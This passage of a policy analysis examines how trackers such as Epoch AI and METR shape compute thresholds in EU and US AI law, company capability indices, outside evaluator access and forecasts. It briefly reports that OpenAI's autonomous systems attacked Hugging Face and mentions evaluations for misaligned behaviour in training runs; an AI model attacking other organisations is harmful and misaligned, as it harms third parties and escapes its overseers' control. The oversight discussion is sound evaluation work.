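| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
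| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | Duties since August 2025 (from August 2027 for older models), fines since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Same dates |

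Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the American ones.

Neither EU threshold is absolute. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models, but its developer can present evidence that it doesn't. The developer can't rely on safety measures it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The 10²³ threshold applies to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video, but it allows exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

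The European Commission says a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, a threshold that exempts most fine-tuning.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

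### Where the numbers came from

The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to define a lasting standard and set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the meantime, citing no source for the number. A common claim is that it came from Epoch AI's database. This is possible, since the database already existed and the threshold is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But anyone who knew GPT-4's rough size and wanted to cover only the next generation of models might have picked the same power of ten. Officials could have learned that size from the press reports that Epoch AI relied on, or from OpenAI, which was discussing safety commitments with the White House that summer.

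The order doesn't cite Epoch AI's database, so it doesn't meet even the first level of influence, though its drafters may well have looked at the database. California and New York probably took their threshold of 10²⁶ from the order. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had also used that threshold. Any influence of Epoch AI's data on the state laws was probably indirect.

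The evidence is better for the EU, mainly on how it applies its thresholds. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Erben and colleagues later wrote that the 10²⁵ threshold was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of that time. One of those colleagues was Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, so even he apparently had no inside knowledge of why the EU chose the number.

The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A version from late 2024 already included the citation. The citation is clear evidence of the first level of influence, but the Commission was explaining a threshold that already existed.

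The Commission also consulted Epoch AI's director, which is the second level. The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six studies, including one by Erben and colleagues. The Commission acknowledges the pool's input in the guidelines, and the Joint Research Centre says the pool's work informed them. The Commission issued the guidelines in July 2025, three months before the Erben study came out, so any influence the study had must have come through drafts and discussions.

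The Commission published the calculations behind its threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. To convert that into a compute threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and only one was below 10²³. It had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation, but changed it after dropping several smaller research models from its examples because they weren't commercial.

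These calculations depended on developers' disclosures and on the same two methods that outside trackers use. One image model took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation:

200,000 × 3,600 s × 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

At 30% utilisation, which is also common, the result would be 6.5 × 10²², below the threshold. The choice of examples and assumptions therefore mattered, although a threshold set at a round power of ten doesn't need precise inputs.

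### Which advice the Commission took

| Question | Advice from Erben and colleagues | What the Commission adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to capture | The 10 to 20 most advanced | "The most advanced models", with no number |
| Where to set the threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | Kept 10²⁵ |
| What to count | By default, all compute that directly updates the deployed model's parameters | The same, plus other compute that adds to its capabilities |
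| How to estimate it | Use both main methods and compare them | Any method, if the developer believes the error is within 30% |
| When to notify | When the developer allocates the compute, again after training, and again when the model is final | Within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts |
| How often to review | Twice a year | When necessary |

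The Commission followed the advice most closely on how to count compute. Like Erben and colleagues, it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation, and it counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, as Epoch AI does. This is evidence of adoption, the third level, but not that Epoch AI in particular influenced the Commission. The guidelines' source for the rule of six operations per parameter per token is a 2020 paper on scaling laws that predates Epoch AI.

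The Commission went further than its advisers on synthetic data. If a developer trains a model on text it generated that isn't publicly available, it must count the compute used to generate that text, including text it discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100. Compute used to generate publicly available text doesn't count, since it may be impossible to tell that text from other public data.

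This exception could matter near the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate training text that it keeps private. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If the developer made the text public, the total would fall to 8 × 10²⁴, although the model would be the same. Erben and colleagues warned that developers would have a reason to design around any definition.

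The 30% margin also means that a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

No public evidence shows that Epoch AI's influence reached the fourth level, where the guidelines would have been different without it. The Commission didn't adopt the clearest recommendation from Epoch AI's director, which was to raise the threshold tenfold.

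### What an outside estimate can enforce

Outside estimates of training compute are much less precise than developers' own records. An estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI grades "likely" has a 90% interval from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶. A model with that estimate could be below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, above the American thresholds, or in between. For GPT-4, whose estimate has the lowest grade, the interval is about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶.

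The table shows how high an estimate must be for its whole interval to lie above each threshold.

| Grade | To clear 10²⁵ FLOP | To clear 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The highest estimate on record, 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra, would clear the American thresholds only if it had the top grade. Estimates for models from the developers that disclose least tend to get the lowest grades, so secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to show that the law covers a model.

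An estimate can still give a regulator a reason to ask questions. The Commission can demand the developer's records, and if the developer failed to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the developer. Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators keep a register of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers and get usage data from cloud companies, though they thought it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission the power to obtain that data. Epoch AI's data centre database could be a starting point for the register, but it often doesn't show which customer is using a site, or for what.

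### How many models the thresholds capture

In June 2025, Epoch AI's *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. The number has probably grown considerably since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

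The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Developers do much of the required testing, so the unit doesn't have to examine every model in depth, and it couldn't if there were hundreds.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, the price of computing and the length of runs. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, and applied this distribution to the expected number of models.

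| By the start of | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | about 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | more than 200 |

Epoch AI's more cautious scenario gives 61 models by 2030, and its most aggressive one gives 528. Epoch counts each new pretraining run once, however many products the developer makes from it, so a law that counted those products separately would cover more models.

The middle projection assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so it may be too high if the recent slowdown in the largest known runs is real. But even the cautious scenario supports Epoch AI's main point that a fixed threshold captures more models each year. A regulator must either raise the threshold or expand.

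Epoch AI's projection and the advice to raise the EU's threshold aren't independent of each other. Alexander Erben commented on a draft of the projection, and Sevilla co-wrote the advice. An official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave "support and input" throughout Epoch AI's work, so at least one government was interested in the count at the time.

### The dispute over fixed thresholds

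The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models were outperforming much larger ones, and developers could improve a model with little extra training compute by using better data, giving it tools or letting it work longer on an answer. Hooker preferred thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. At the time, she ran the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in these rules, but others can check her argument against public data.

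DeepSeek-V3 was trained with roughly 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, yet it scored slightly higher on MMLU than GPT-4, which is probably above the threshold. The Commission could designate a model like this individually, but that decision would not depend on the threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in a 2024 paper. They accepted that compute is a crude measure and proposed using it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Other evidence, such as capability tests, would then determine what the developer has to do. Some false alarms from the filter are acceptable, because a closer look will clear a harmless model. Heim had also helped build Epoch AI's database, which supplied the data, and he co-wrote the study that advised the Commission on using thresholds.

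The filter argument suits California's law fairly well, since much of what the law requires is publication and reporting. The argument is a weaker defence of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, because all the duties for systemic risk apply as soon as a model crosses that threshold. If the developer contests the classification, the duties continue until the Commission accepts its arguments.

Both sides can agree that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but it isn't obvious whether it should rise or fall. If the law is meant to cover models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the slower of the two rates of improvement Epoch AI has estimated, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP set in 2023 would have fallen to about 5 × 10²³ by 2026, which could cover hundreds of models. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already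 found at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP.

If the law is instead meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold should rise with the frontier. The AI Act's definition supports this reading, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that the definition doesn't refer to a fixed level of capability. The drawback is that some models would no longer be covered, even though they hadn't become any safer. Erben and colleagues accept this drawback partly because society can adapt to a familiar capability, for example by using other AI models for defence.

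### The EU's review and the American change of approach

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu reproduces the text). France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to contest their classification. This broad support makes it harder to credit Epoch AI with any future change.

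The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the law. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, but gave lower priority to work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If only the threshold changes, the law will still depend mainly on compute. As of April 2026, the Commission hadn't committed to an update. An undated page, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

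The US federal government has had no general compute threshold for models since Trump revoked the 2023 order. In June 2026, a new executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

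In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether compute, test results or officials' judgement determines which models it covers, or whether public estimates play any part. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a developer can calculate in advance whether its model will be presumed to pose systemic risk.

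## Use by official reports, companies, forecasters and investors

Lawmakers publish drafts and consultation papers, so outsiders can sometimes trace where a threshold came from. Other users of tracking data leave less evidence of how they used it. An official report may cite the data in a footnote and a forecaster may publish a model, but companies and investors rarely explain which figures influenced their decisions.

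### Official reports

More than 100 AI experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, which summarises evidence for decision-makers and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes one of the report's main claims, that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

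The half-hour figure probably comes from METR's time horizons at 80% reliability. On the tasks METR used in 2025, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 138 minutes. For a model with a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or about 35 minutes. The experts seem to have chosen the more cautious of METR's two measures. They also report that computing power has grown exponentially since 2012. The most likely source is Epoch AI's database, though OpenAI's older series starts in the same year.

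Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a summary for policymakers, includes a chart credited to Epoch AI. The chart shows 55 notable models from industry in 2024, five from companies working with universities, and none from universities alone. Industry does lead, but the zero partly reflects Epoch AI's notability criteria, which favour expensive models over recent academic ones. A legislator who didn't know this could easily conclude that universities had stopped producing important models.

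Epoch AI's report on its impact in 2025 lists two other official uses: the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) and a Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (October 2025). The list gives only titles and dates, not which figures the two publications used or for what claims, so it supports only the first level of influence. Federal Reserve notes present staff views and don't set policy.

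### Anthropic's version of the capability index

Anthropic reports results from its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. The internal and public scores overlap little, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public one. In April 2026, a day after publishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) changed its wording to make clear that the company's index was separate from Epoch AI's.

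Anthropic uses the index to check whether progress is speeding up. It fits two straight lines to its record scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled in pace. Before Mythos Preview, the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which put the model roughly five months ahead of the trend:

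5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years

*Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong, took the jump as a possible sign of a faster trend. But one data point isn't enough to tell a one-off jump from a new slope. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about a point above the old trend line, though it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so didn't change the record.

METR had much more data when it examined the question at Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Globaia notes that the figure Anthropic had published in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was lower, and that the difference was mainly due to METR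 including newer, unreleased models.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The ratio also depends on every AECI point being the same size, which is as doubtful as it is for the ECI. Outsiders can test differently stretched scales on Epoch AI's public data, but not on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

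METR roughly guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be only 1.2 times as fast without AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

Anthropic's judgement of its own risks depends partly on how much AI speeds up its research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described this speed-up as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of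 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

Anthropic's use of the index is good evidence for the third level of influence, adoption, but not for the fourth. The underlying statistics come from educational testing, so Anthropic could have built a similar index without Epoch AI, and it had other evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research.

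Google DeepMind also uses the "Rosetta Stone" approach behind the ECI. Rohin Shah, a research scientist there, told Epoch AI that the company applies it to internal models and that the results support "a wide variety of decision-making", but he didn't name a decision. The company was also trying to extend the approach to forecast dangerous capabilities, though Shah wasn't yet sure it would use the result. Google DeepMind funded the original research, so its use of the method is less surprising.

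### What METR may see and publish

METR gained deeper access to Anthropic in October 2026 and to OpenAI in November. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers METR and three other organisations. The table compares the terms with those of two METR projects that began earlier.

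| Project | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment (published 20 October) | The internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic (5 November) | Eleven weeks of work, internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| New arrangement at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
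| New arrangement at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from one large training run | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

The terms alone are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. An evaluator that looks deeper finds more that the company wants to keep private. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had a veto, redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster.

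METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence showed. They also have to consider METR's incentives. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. METR had also planned to check how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety work, but Anthropic cancelled that part midway, before METR had any findings.

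OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

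METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for another of the four evaluators, Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

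METR's earlier research explains only part of this new access. Its reputation probably affected who got access more than whether the companies granted it at all. Altman made the promise after details emerged that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and after Anthropic had said that it would set up such a programme. Both companies also cite a White House accord on outside evaluation.

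The same incident led METR's president, Chris Painter, to give written testimony to the Senate on 30 September, which METR lists in its *Updates*. This testimony counts as consultation, the second level of influence. *Updates* also lists METR's responses to public requests for comment, but these are weaker evidence because anyone can send one.

### Forecasters and a funder

A simple timeline model extends METR's trend until the time horizon reaches the length at which the forecaster thinks AI could automate some kind of work. If the longest horizon is now 27 hours and the target is a working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 6.2 times, but the date depends heavily on the other assumptions.

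| Assumption | Months to reach the target |
|---|---|
| A doubling every 3.6 months | 22 |
| A doubling every 7 months | 43 |
| A doubling every 3.6 months, but the target is 20,000 hours | 34 |
| 3.6 months at first, then each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 17 |

METR's data provide the starting point and the recent rate. They can't show how long a horizon a model would need to do a researcher's job, and the assumed length alone adds a year in the third row.

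Some forecasters use the ECI to estimate how fast software improves in their models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Epoch AI that the project had used the index to set this number in its forthcoming model. The estimate depends heavily on the source. Epoch AI's older study of language models gives efficiency gains of 2.8-fold a year, or 22-fold over three years. Its estimate from the ECI is about sixfold a year, or 216-fold over three years.

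Time horizons and ECI scores both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and they track each other closely. Acceleration in both is therefore weaker evidence than acceleration in two independent measures would be. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also examines revenue, which depends on customer spending rather than test results. Revenue at leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so overall growth would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even if neither company had sped up.

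Organizations that track AI progress also help forecast it. According to METR, one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

Coefficient Giving uses Epoch AI's figures and is also Epoch AI's largest funder. Luke Muehlhauser says that Coefficient Giving's strategy for AI grants depends on when it expects powerful AI to arrive, a forecast that draws on Epoch AI's numbers. An error that made powerful AI look closer than it is might lead the funder to spend more on urgent AI work, possibly including more tracking by Epoch AI. Muehlhauser's account is some of the best evidence that the numbers influence a decision-maker, because he explains what the funder uses them for. However, he doesn't name a grant that would have been different without them, and he isn't neutral about the value of a grantee.

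In Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, another donor reports giving to Epoch AI because they thought its work was good and hoped it helped key decision-makers, but admits to not having checked much of that work carefully. The donor had once suspected an error in how Epoch AI counted a model's parameters, but was convinced by the case for its approach in a later Epoch AI newsletter.

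### A time horizon misread

In February 2026, METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 14.5 hours, spread widely online. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* said the model could "reliably complete" tasks that take a skilled person nearly 15 hours, but METR had estimated a 50% chance of success on such tasks. At 80% reliability, the horizon was about an hour and ten minutes.

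METR soon corrected a fault in its method, and the 50% horizon fell to about 12 hours. Readers who believed the headline were misled far more by the word "reliably" than by METR's error. A manager who gave the model 14-hour jobs would have expected nearly all of them to succeed, but about half would have failed, even if the jobs were as tidy as METR's tasks.

### Investors

Investors pay Epoch AI for advice, but how they use it is largely unknown. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists clients and their project topics, such as reinforcement learning for Sequoia, but not any investments that followed.

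Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* also advertises retainers with answers within 24 hours, and monitoring of data centres that aren't yet in its database. Paying clients may therefore learn about a site before the public does. The contracts are evidence that clients consulted Epoch AI, and because they paid, they probably expected the advice to be useful, but a fund that made money from it would have little reason to explain how.

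### Epoch AI's evidence of its own influence

Most of the numbers in Epoch AI's impact report measure attention. The table gives the highest level of influence that each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence for 2025 | Level supported |
|---|---|
| 107 notable mentions in media and reports, twice as many as in 2024 | Cited |
| 987,000 active website users, 4.3 times as many as in 2024 | None by itself |
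| Briefings for members of Congress, their staff and the UK's AI directorate | Consulted |
| A German policy group's report, based on Epoch AI's data, that informed talks with senior policymakers | Cited; consulted only at second hand |
| Statements that forecasters, Google DeepMind and Coefficient Giving use its numbers or methods | Adopted |

Part of the growth in mentions and visitors may reflect greater public interest in AI. The testimonials have a more serious problem, because Epoch AI surveyed people who benefit from its work and published some of the replies. Of the ten people quoted, one works at an AI company and the other nine work at a funder, a university, or research and policy groups. None is a serving official or an investor. One of the ten says people in Washington policy circles trust Epoch AI across political camps, but doesn't link its work to any decision.

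The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says that two bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, incorporated its research, and that its recommendations on checking chips' locations appear in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Outsiders can compare its papers with those texts. But CNAS had also recommended location checks shortly before the plan came out, so a match wouldn't show which group, if either, influenced the plan.

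Academic work on evidence in AI policy doesn't necessarily test claims that a particular estimate changed a particular decision. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) discusses the separate question of how policy could help produce better evidence, since officials often make important decisions with little of it. Rishi Bommasani is also one of the people who praise Epoch AI in its impact report.

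A better test would start before the decisions are made. Researchers with no ties to the trackers could pick 20 forthcoming rules and record what each organisation recommended for them. Afterwards, they would compare successive drafts and interview officials, asking first what evidence had mattered and only later about particular trackers. The results would include rules that the trackers did not affect, which an impact report can leave out.

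Corrections to published data offer an easier way to test how much forecasts depend on that data. In January 2026, new tasks lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. In a model that needs 6.2 more doublings, this brings the forecast date forward by about four months. If a forecaster cites METR's trend but didn't change the forecast after this correction, the trend probably influenced the forecast less than the citation suggests.

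Researchers could also offer a briefing to a random half of legislative offices and then compare the bills and questions from the two halves. This experiment wouldn't work for a decision like whether Anthropic has crossed its early warning threshold, because only one company makes it. Evidence of what influenced that decision would have to come from internal drafts and memos, which Anthropic would need to let outsiders read and quote.
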